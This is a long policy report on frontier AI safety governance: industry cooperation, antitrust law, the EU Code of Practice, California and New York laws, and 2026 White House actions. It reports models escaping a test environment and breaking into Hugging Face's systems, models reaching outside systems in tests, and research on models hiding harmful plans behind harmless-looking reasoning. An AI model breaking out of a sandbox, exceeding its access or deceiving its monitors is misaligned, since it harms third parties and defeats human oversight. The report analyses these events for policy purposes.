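Both companies had presented the exercise as a pilot, and OpenAI said it hoped to see more such work across the industry. The companies do not appear to have published a second round, and no other pair of leading developers is known to have run a similar exercise. By 2026 their political differences had pushed the two further apart. A government could have made the exercise routine by asking every developer to take part each year, and the testing centre could have proposed this.

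### The joint paper on models' written reasoning

In July 2025 about 40 researchers, including staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon, published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a paper on a safety method that competition could destroy. Many recent models work through a problem in ordinary words before answering. Developers can read this text, or have another model read it, and sometimes catch a plan to cheat on a test or deceive a user before the model carries it out.

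The method works because a model can do only limited reasoning without writing it out. On a hard problem, it needs the written text as a kind of working memory, so whatever matters to the solution is likely to appear there. A model may also write down its intentions on easier problems because of how it learned to reason, but the researchers considered this less dependable.

The researchers called the opportunity fragile for several reasons. As developers train models more heavily on getting the right result, the models' written reasoning may become less readable. If developers also reward reasoning that looks harmless, a model may learn to write harmless text while still pursuing a harmful plan. And new kinds of models might not reason in words at all. They asked developers to measure how readable their models' reasoning remained, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to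 train and release a model.

This is a typical case for coordination between rivals. If unreadable reasoning turns out to be cheaper or more capable, the first company to adopt it gains an advantage and the others will feel pressure to follow, though all of them might prefer that nobody adopt it. But the paper's recommendations came from individual scientists whose employers did not promise to follow them, so product teams can still choose a faster design.

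The paper was not entirely independent of governments either, since one of its two lead authors worked at the UK AI Security Institute. The other worked at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Staff at these outside bodies could bring the companies' researchers together partly because neither body competed with the companies.

In January 2026 the Forum published its own brief on reading models' reasoning, which moved the discussion from a group of individual researchers to an organisation that speaks for six companies. Like the researchers, though, the Forum cannot stop a member from abandoning the method.

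### What antitrust law allows

None of this cooperation settled what conditions a model must meet before release or how fast companies should develop the next one. Members of the Forum exchange warnings and describe good practice, OpenAI and Anthropic compared finished products, and the researchers offered advice. An agreement on release or pace would have required each company to give up sales in return for its competitors doing the same. Rivalry alone is enough to deter companies from such a deal, which would also carry serious legal risk.

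The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some of them, such as price-fixing, without considering any justification. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Warning a rival about a jailbreak poses little legal risk under either test, since each company remains free to decide what to sell and when. An agreement to delay better models is riskier because it restricts what customers pay for.

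A safety motive may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and unsafe buildings. The court held, in effect, that Congress had already chosen competition, and that an industry could not override that choice by arguing that competition was dangerous. Developers who agreed to slow down because racing was unsafe would be making a similar argument.

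A lawsuit filed in September 2026 claims that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google illegally agreed to slow AI development, potentially harming their paying subscribers (AP, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). This is only an allegation, and several chief executives can publicly call for a slower pace, and even act alike, without having agreed to anything. But a company's lawyers will advise against a meeting with rivals that might later look like the one where they made the agreement.

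Legal uncertainty can also discourage harmless cooperation. The Forum has built legal checks into its information-sharing system, and Meserole told Congress that effective sharing depends on clear guidance about what antitrust and export control law allow. The problem began before the reversal. In December 2024, while Biden was still president, the federal agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which made it less clear what was allowed.

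AI companies wanted more than guidance, and responded by asking Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The term "moat-digging" suggests that the administration saw the request as an attempt by large companies to keep smaller ones out. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted that companies asking for both safety rules and antitrust exemptions were sincere, as Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported. Critics of big business, who usually disagree with Ferguson, shared his doubts. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a "ruse".

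Ferguson's objection is weaker than it seems, because a company that wants a rule for everyone can ask for permission to make an agreement until the rule exists without contradicting itself. The suspicion about motives is harder to dismiss, because a slowdown agreed by the leading companies would protect their lead, and they would decide when it ended.

Most of the competition law experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption but thought that guidance from the agencies would help. One said that industries had long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another feared that if the agencies accepted safety as an excuse, they would soon have to accept other social goals. A third argued that the major developers had shown they would not protect the public and that the government should regulate them directly. The Chamber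 is a business lobby, but these opinions hardly match what its largest technology firms want. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thought that existing law leaves developers more room for joint safety work than the debate over an exemption implies.

A willing government could help in several ways, which differ in how much protection they give:

- The Justice Department can issue a business review letter saying that it does not intend to challenge a described plan. The letter offers some comfort, but it does not prevent a private lawsuit like the one in September.
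- Under the Defense Production Act, which Biden used to collect safety reports, the government can sponsor a voluntary agreement between companies in the interests of national defence. Companies that keep to its terms gain a defence against antitrust claims. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power to let suppliers coordinate the distribution of medical equipment.
- Congress can pass an exemption, or a law that sets release conditions itself. With such a law, competitors would not need to agree on anything.

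Companies may also jointly ask the government for a rule that would slow them all down, because the law protects joint petitions to government, but they may not simply impose the same rule on themselves. A government that convenes developers can therefore impose a slowdown that the Forum cannot.

### A standards body without government oversight

In September 2026, three of the Forum's founders were working to create a stronger body than the Forum. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was developing an industry standards body with Anthropic and Google, an idea that came from Demis Hassabis, according to AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The talks began before Dario Amodei publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards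 Body*.

The planned body is provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and had first wanted it to have federal oversight. The plan for federal oversight stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

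According to a Chinese account by 李, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, accredit auditors and spell out how developers should carry out their existing promises. The last task would address the vagueness of the 2023 White House commitments. The planners had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. Some thought the government's testing centre lacked the resources for the job.

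The organisers did not expect to include Meta or most developers of open models in the first round of assessments, though a developer could be added later if its model was capable enough. Some people in the industry feared that this would let three companies write rules that their competitors would eventually have to follow. One person who had worked with the Forum doubted that another institution would solve the problem.

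The companies' chosen model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American stockbrokers run and pay for. Federal law requires most brokers to belong to FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. A broker that FINRA expels can no longer do business with the public. The new authority lacks this legal backing, so a developer could leave it and go on selling its models. A developer that the authority refused to certify could also sue its competitors for trying to shut it out of the market.

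The White House had told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved, according to the same Chinese account. But it had dismissed their request for the legal protection that would have made a far-reaching agreement safe to sign.

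## European and state rules as a substitute for federal backing

The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were planning in September 2026 had no legal backing. However, the European Union (EU), California and New York had already adopted rules on severe risks from AI, which turned some of frontier developers' voluntary commitments into legal duties.

A rule in one jurisdiction can sustain a safety practice in another because most safety work concerns the model itself, and developers usually sell the same model everywhere. Once a company has written a safety framework for EU regulators, it saves almost nothing by withdrawing it in the United States. The company also knows that its competitors must do the same work. American developers lost that assurance at the federal level when Trump ended Biden's reporting requirement.

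European rules have less effect outside Europe on decisions that a company can make separately for each market. In 2024 Meta withheld a new Llama model that could interpret images from release in the EU, citing unpredictable regulation there, while planning to release it elsewhere. A European regulator could likewise block a dangerous model in the EU while Americans continued to use it.

### What the European Code asks of developers

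The EU's AI Act entered into force in 2024, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers of the most advanced models must evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order, belongs in this group.

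The Act states these duties briefly. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, details one way to meet them. Signing is voluntary. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, regulators presume that signatories that follow the Code comply with the Act, while companies that don't sign must demonstrate compliance by other means.

The Code's chapter on safety and security, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, is far more specific than anything the companies had signed before. Each signatory writes a safety framework with measurable risk tiers based on what its models can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. The signatory also estimates when its models will pass the highest tier they have already reached. It sends an unredacted copy of the framework to the AI Office, the part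 of the Commission that enforces these rules, within five business days of confirming it, and reassesses the framework at least once a year.

A signatory may develop, sell or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a safety margin in case its tests missed something or its safeguards fail. If the risks are too high, it must add safeguards and reassess the model before proceeding, and if necessary keep the model off the market or withdraw it. This rule is close to the Seoul promise to hold back a model whose risks a company cannot contain. The company still sets its own criteria, but it must now justify them to a regulator. The rule contains no exception for what competitors do. OpenAI could try to write its clause about rivals into its criteria, but it would have to explain to the AI Office why the resulting risk was acceptable.

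Before a model goes on sale, the company sends the AI Office a Model Report. The report includes the results of all relevant tests, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test, and the reasons for believing that the risks are acceptable. The company must also say what would make those reasons invalid and how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. Other information worth reporting, according to the Code, includes a model's written reasoning becoming harder for people to read. Researchers from rival companies had warned about this change in July 2025.

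Signatories must also let independent evaluators examine their models free of charge, normally including the version with the fewest safeguards. Companies may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules and, except in unusual cases, may not delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* welcomed the outside evaluations as an answer to the complaint that companies evaluate their own models. The Code allows exceptions, such as for a model similar to one already shown to be safe.

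A company that learns its model was involved in a serious incident has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property or the environment.

The Code requires every signatory to assess four kinds of risk: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The American testing centre's list of priorities includes neither loss of control nor harmful manipulation. OpenAI had just dropped persuasion from its own framework, but by signing the Code it agreed to assess harmful manipulation, a similar risk.

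### Signatures, refusals and American pressure

The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta is not on the list, and neither is any leading Chinese developer.

Mistral signed the Code even though it had published no safety framework under the Seoul commitments. Signing does not necessarily change what outsiders can see, because a signatory must give its full framework to the AI Office but has to publish only a summary, and only where necessary.

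Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, announced in July 2025 that the company would not sign the Code, saying that it created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the Act. The complaint about going beyond the Act has some basis, since the Act does not mention random samples or a limit of 30 business days. But Meta gained less freedom by refusing than the announcement implied, because it still owes the four duties in the Act and must persuade the AI Office, without the benefit of the presumption, that it complies.

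xAI said when it signed the safety chapter that other parts of the Act and the Code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright rules went too far. Even so, Brussels had obtained something from xAI that the Biden White House had not, since xAI never joined the 2023 commitments. The signature did not make xAI a careful developer, as its F from the Future of Life Institute a year later suggests.

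In April 2025 Bloomberg reported that the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission to object to the draft Code, two months after Vance attacked European regulation in Paris. The pressure had little visible effect on signatures. Within about four months, five of the six members of the Frontier Model Forum had signed or said they would. Google did so while warning that the Act and the Code could slow AI in Europe.

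The companies had little to gain by siding with Washington, because the Act would bind them whether they signed or not. Meta's refusal matched the administration's view, but Meta had criticised the draft Code before the American letter, and there is no evidence that officials asked it not to sign. The number of signatories may have fallen since. The newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* reported 29 when the AI Office set up a group for them, while the Commission's later list has 22, including xAI. The leading American signatories appear in both.

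American pressure may have had more effect on how firmly the EU applies its rules. A *New York Times* report, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), found that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation, and that the Commission's leaders were undecided about regulating more strictly because of the possible economic and geopolitical harm if other countries did not follow. Europe had its own reasons for these fears, so it is hard to tell how much American pressure contributed.

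### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could not penalise developers that ignored their duties. On 2 August 2026, it gained the power to demand documents, access and evaluate models, order corrections, and impose fines (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). It can also restrict a model's access to the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

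The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, and those with the most advanced models had to answer extra questions about systemic risk. The requests mostly concerned safety and copyright. They are a preliminary step that may lead to a formal investigation (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026).

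In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The incident alarmed European politicians more than any other and exposed a possible gap in the law. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. It was unclear whether OpenAI had broken any rule, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. The Code covers development as well as sale, but the regulator's power to fine comes from the Act.

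In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. In an open letter, three civil society groups, joined by Stuart Russell and others, urged EU leaders to go further if necessary, up to fines and removal from the market. The signatories also pointed out that the most demanding duties rely on companies' own reports, and that the EU needs the means to check them.

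The EU has limited means of enforcing its AI rules. The unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*) and about 40 two months later. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter had recommended 100 staff, assuming that only 5 to 15 companies would fall under the rules on systemic risk. They warned that the computing threshold might soon cover hundreds of models. A staff of 40 can probably read a dozen developers' reports but cannot repeat many of their tests.

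The AI Office can legally require a developer to answer questions about its most advanced models, a power no American body has had since January 2025. By late November the Office was still gathering information and had not announced a fine.

### California's SB 53

On 29 September 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, the first American law aimed specifically at severe risks from frontier models. It took effect on 1 January 2026. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill a year earlier. Brookings described the law as California filling a gap left by a stalled federal debate.

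SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold that Biden's order used for general-purpose models. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version with their reasons within 30 days. The framework must address catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

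When a company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report covering matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and say how outsiders took part, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). They may include all this in the model card they would have published anyway. The law would therefore have applied to a delay like Google's with Gemini 2.5 Pro, if the model was above the threshold.

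Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face might not qualify on that ground. Large developers also send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and may not retaliate against employees who report a catastrophic danger.

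Penalties are capped at $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can seek them. That is at most 0.2% of a "large" developer's annual revenue, so the fine itself will deter few companies. The bigger change is that a company now breaks the law if it ignores its own published framework. Investors and journalists could always accuse a developer of not following its policy, but now the state can take it to court.

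Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it, but said it would prefer a federal standard. OpenAI did not endorse the bill. In August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the European Code or a safety agreement with the federal testing centre, which would have let one set of commitments satisfy several governments. Meta called the finished law a positive step. Trade groups including TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, mainly because they wanted Congress to set a single national rule.

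### New York's RAISE Act

New York followed with a law that its legislature had written to be stricter. The legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It would also have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark worried that the bill was too broad and that smaller companies could face large fines for technical mistakes.

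Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, eight days after Trump had ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, on condition that the legislature amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". After she had agreed on the changes, OpenAI and Anthropic both spoke favorably of the law and again asked for federal legislation.

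Governor Hochul signed the amendments to New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, they defined large developers by California's revenue threshold of $500 million instead of by computing costs, and cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million. They also removed the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

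New York's rules still differ from California's in some ways. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and large developers must also file disclosures with the state's Department of Financial Services, which can write further rules without returning to the legislature. The department's role could matter more than the fines, since it has long experience supervising banks and insurers.

Hochul's amendments weakened the law but made it easier for companies to comply with. A developer that already publishes a framework for California can use nearly the same document in New York. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) described the result as a state-led American approach without federal legislation. This approach falls well short of a national law, but few frontier developers could stop doing business in either state.

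### Which promises became law

The table compares the main promises of 2023 and 2024 with the legal duties. The European column separates what the Act requires of every developer of the most advanced models from what appears only in the Code.

| Promise | EU | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Test major models, partly with outside experts (White House) | The Act requires tests; the Code adds outside evaluators | Large developers must describe their assessments and any outside role |
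| Share information about dangers with competitors (White House) | The Code encourages it | No duty |
| Protect unreleased model weights (White House) | The Act requires adequate security | Large developers must publish their approach and follow it |
| Report publicly on significant models (White House) | The Code requires a detailed report to the AI Office and, where necessary, a public summary | Developers must publish a report at release |
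| Mark AI-generated content (White House) | The Act requires it | Not in these two laws |
| Research societal risks and use AI on major problems (White House) | No duty | No duty |
| Publish a safety framework (Seoul) | The Code requires a framework for the AI Office and, where necessary, a public summary | Large developers must publish and follow one |
| Hold back a model whose risks are too high (Seoul) | The Code requires it | No duty |

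The promises that became law mostly cover documentation, testing and security. Legislators could copy them easily because the leading companies were already doing much of what they required. The states left out the Seoul promise to hold back a model, which would burden a developer the most. Only the European Code contains that promise, and Meta did not sign the Code.

The White House commitments set no deadline for reporting an accident to a government, but all three jurisdictions now set one. In 2026 OpenAI still had no written rule requiring it to report serious incidents, although it had signed a Code that obliged it to adopt one.

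### A floor for cooperation or a replacement for it

Supporters of these laws see them as a legal minimum that stops the least careful company from undercutting the rest and leaves every company free to do more. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's GPAI Code called it a possible starting point for global standards. In July 2026, OpenAI published an account of how its safety work matched the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

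The opposing worry is that companies will do only what the law requires. The 2023 White House commitments expire when regulation takes effect, but the text does not specify which government's regulation. A company could therefore argue that EU and California laws have already ended its commitments, including those that no law has replaced, such as sharing information with competitors.

Developers' actions in 2025 and 2026 give each side some support, since their frameworks became fuller while their promises to pause became weaker. Laws may have encouraged the weakening by making a company's own text enforceable, because a lawyer will advise against publishing a strict promise that the attorney general can sue over. But Anthropic blamed too little regulation for its change, and OpenAI added its clause about rivals before either state law passed. The laws more likely kept the frameworks in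 place than caused the promises to weaken.

The leading American developers already had safety frameworks by the Paris summit, so the laws did not create them. None has withdrawn its framework since then, and since January 2026 Californian law has prohibited large developers from doing so.

Regulation cannot easily replace cooperation that depends on trust between companies. No law made OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models, and reporting duties could even discourage the Frontier Model Forum's members from warning one another. European officials have at least tried to bring competitors together. The AI Office chairs a taskforce of the Code's signatories, which has discussed how to forecast dangerous capabilities and recognise harmful manipulation, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. The taskforce met for the fourth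 time in July 2026. American companies were thus discussing severe risks with one another at a government's invitation again, two months before the White House had them sign an accord of its own.

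## The White House convenes developers again in 2026

The Trump administration turned to the developers again because some of their models had become very good at hacking. In the spring of 2026, officials feared that systems such as Anthropic's unreleased Mythos could endanger national security and the economy, according to Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026). Over the following months, several developers disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests. Between May and December, the White House asked companies first for early access to new models, then for a shared safety promise, and finally for deadlines for fulfilling it.

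The administration did not present these steps as a change of mind. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet on the first of them, still credited Trump with eliminating Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies".

### The order that Trump postponed

The White House had planned to announce an executive order on 21 May 2026, and several companies meant to send executives to the signing. Trump called off the signing a few hours beforehand. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and was worried about competition with China, CyberScoop (2026) reported.

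The draft, which officials had sent to companies two days earlier, invited developers to show the government their most capable models before release. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), it asked for the models at least 90 days ahead. A company that waited three months could have fallen behind a competitor that did not.

Politico reported that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks opposed the draft and that OpenAI supported it. Sacks had left his post as Trump's AI adviser but still attended briefings on the order, where he reportedly indicated that he would not block it. According to Fortune (2026), he later told Trump that voluntary vetting would in effect be a licensing system, and that a future administration could easily make it compulsory.

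A few people with direct access to the president stopped the order, though the industry as a whole had not opposed it. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) described technology companies as broadly supportive of testing, which the leading developers already allowed under their agreements with the Commerce Department. Axios also reported that it was unresolved whether a company that had given a model to the US government would still be free to show it to allied countries for their own tests. Four months later, this question led to the dispute over British testing.

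### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, in private on 2 June. It was published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Much of the order concerns defending government networks. It also required the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could voluntarily coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes.

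Section 3 deals with new models. It gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design a review that works as follows:

1. The government develops a classified set of tests for hacking ability and decides what level makes a system a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign electronic intelligence and protects secret government networks, makes this determination after consulting other officials.
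2. A developer may ask whether a model it is still building meets the definition.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules that protect its trade secrets.
4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", who get the model next, so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The 30-day period ends when the company releases the model to trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. The order sets no length for the time between the two releases, so a company that follows the whole procedure could wait more than a month before selling the model to the public.

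| Subject | Draft of May | Order signed on 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Review period | 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Participation | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Compulsory licensing | Reportedly ruled out | Ruled out in section 3(c) |
| Who defines a covered model | The government | The government, through the NSA's director |
| Commerce Department's role | Agencies consult the head of NIST | Agencies consult the commerce secretary, through the head of NIST |

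The only large difference between the draft and the signed order is the review period. The draft gave 90 days, which the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) describes as a maximum and SiliconANGLE as a minimum. Some in the industry had wanted 14 days. The draft was already voluntary. *Trump Postpones AI Executive Order After Tech Leaders Raise Concerns* (2026), from Particle.news, says the draft disclaimed any licensing requirement, though it is a weak source because it summarizes other outlets' reporting. Sean Cooksey of BGR, formerly Vance's counsel, thought Sacks had won little more than a delay, because Trump then signed "practically the same document".

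The White House was nonetheless anxious to avoid the appearance of regulation. "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models," it wrote on social media that day (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

Commerce Department testers had been examining unreleased models throughout Trump's term, which the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) overlooked when it called the order the administration's first direct engagement with the evaluation of frontier models before release. The order was new in that the president himself asked for such access, and intelligence and security agencies would run the process.

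Biden's order required companies to report their own test results, whereas Trump's lets them voluntarily give officials access to the model itself. Trump's order also determines which models are covered by measured ability instead of computing power. This is an improvement in principle, but the order considers only hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at cyberattacks would not be covered.

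It was less clear how voluntary the review would be in practice. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) at the law firm Skadden pointed out in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that the order has no penalty for staying out, but that companies that did might find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners. Sacks's worry about licensing therefore had some basis. Section 3(c) partly addresses it, because officials cannot cite that section as authority for a licence, but a later president could still issue a different order, or Congress could pass a law.

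### The unpublished framework

CBS News reported that officials finished the testing framework in August, roughly on time, but had still not published it in September. The definition of a covered model was classified from the start. Outsiders therefore could not read the terms on which developers were handing over their models, or learn how officials would choose the trusted partners.

Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. Publishing a test for hacking ability would show attackers what the government considers dangerous, and a developer could train its model to score just below the threshold. Neither reason applies to the review procedure. The government could have published how long a review takes, who sees the results and what happens when the company disagrees, all without revealing any test questions.

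Secrecy also makes it harder for rivals to cooperate through the framework, because a developer deciding whether to join could not look up what its competitors had agreed to.

### How the accord came about

The framework remained out of public view, but the White House obtained a public agreement. On 29 September Trump hosted more than 30 people for lunch, most of them well-known technology executives, and six of their companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. He also ordered federal agencies that day to stop using the term "artificial intelligence", according to The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026).

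*‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), citing Semafor and Politico, reports that the idea for the accord came from Zuckerberg. At a state dinner for China's president the week before, he sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, and they talked about AI. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that developers use, and circulated a draft. Huang gathered support among the other guests. Two of Politico's sources said he and administration officials also helped shape the text.

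Zuckerberg had reportedly opposed the government's voluntary review in May. His part in the accord is consistent with that, because the accord leaves the checking to the companies and to people they hire.

After lunch Trump took questions on the White House driveway for about half an hour with the executives standing behind him. Their companies got public credit, as they had from Biden in 2023, and Trump got something to show worried voters five weeks before the midterm elections. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll earlier that month, 73% of respondents were concerned that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow development, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Trump also defended the rapid building of data centres.

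### The four layers

The accord has fewer than 400 words. It calls for four layers of control at any company that trains and deploys frontier models (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

The first layer is internal controls. A company monitors what its model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both during training and after release. The controls cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. The company should also make sure that its models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which clearly refers to the incidents of the preceding months.

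The second layer is an internal team that checks that the controls and monitoring work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal. The third is an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses the same controls. An independent committee of the company's board of directors oversees all three layers. It receives reports from the people running the controls, the internal team and the external auditor or evaluator, and must ensure that the company deals with what they find.

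Large companies have their accounts checked in much the same way. The arrangement is useful when a company's own staff may have reason to play down a danger, because the auditor can report bad news to the board without going through the managers who want to launch the product. It works less well if nobody has agreed on what the auditor should measure. Accountants have detailed rules for deciding whether a set of books is accurate, but no comparable rules exist for deciding whether a model is under control.

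The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. These meetings could eventually produce the missing rules, although antitrust law still limits what competitors can agree on.

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". It contains no penalties, and at first it had no dates. Its last paragraph says it "may make sense" eventually to turn the steps into law, and commits the companies to them regardless.

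The accord went further than the administration's June order and its testing centre's list of priorities by calling for companies to monitor whether their models behave as intended, whatever the type of danger. The president thus signed a text that covers the risk of losing control of a model.

### Who signed and who did not

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. The first four companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum. Its other two members, Microsoft and Amazon, reportedly did not sign, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch.

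Microsoft's absence is hard to explain by an unwillingness to make safety promises, since the company had signed the European Code in full and had agreed in May to let American and British officials test its models. Its absence still matters because Microsoft develops its own models and also holds stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, as New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026), an AFP report, notes.

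The White House won over xAI and Meta, the two leading American developers that had been hardest to persuade elsewhere. xAI had never joined the 2023 commitments and is not in the Forum, and Meta had refused to sign the European Code. Both were evidently willing to accept a short text with no regulator behind it. Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was a start and something "that the whole industry could come to". It was made by finding terms that the whole industry could accept, which is also why it asks for so little.

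Nvidia differs from the other five signatories because it is mainly their supplier, though it also builds models and signed the White House commitments in September 2023. It has much less to gain than they do from releasing a risky model early, and a good deal to lose if the public turns against the industry.

### Comparison with the 2023 commitments

Levi and colleagues saw the June order as a continuation of Biden's approach, since in 2023 the White House had also asked developers to test their models before release. The accord is even closer in form to the 2023 commitments, because both are joint promises that rivals made at the president's invitation, though their contents overlap less than one might expect.

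| Subject | 2023 White House commitments | 2026 White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Seven companies at first, sixteen by July 2024 | Six companies |
| Models covered | Mostly future models, more powerful than existing ones | Frontier models in training and in use |
| Outside scrutiny | Independent experts help to attack the model | An external auditor assesses the company's controls |
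| Role of the board | None | An independent committee oversees the controls |
| Cooperation with rivals | Share information about dangers; join a standards forum | Meet regularly to set standards |
| Protection of model weights | Specific measures | No separate promise |
| Public reports | On significant new models | No promise |
| Bias, AI-generated content, societal risks | Covered | Not covered |
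| Later regulation | Promises last until it arrives | It "may make sense" |

The 2026 accord improves on the 2023 text, which is mostly about what a company should do, by focusing mostly on who should check that the company has done it. A company could keep its 2023 promise to test a model and then ignore the results, whereas the accord makes named parts of the company responsible for fixing the problems that tests find. The accord also applies during training, when some of the worst incidents of 2026 took place.

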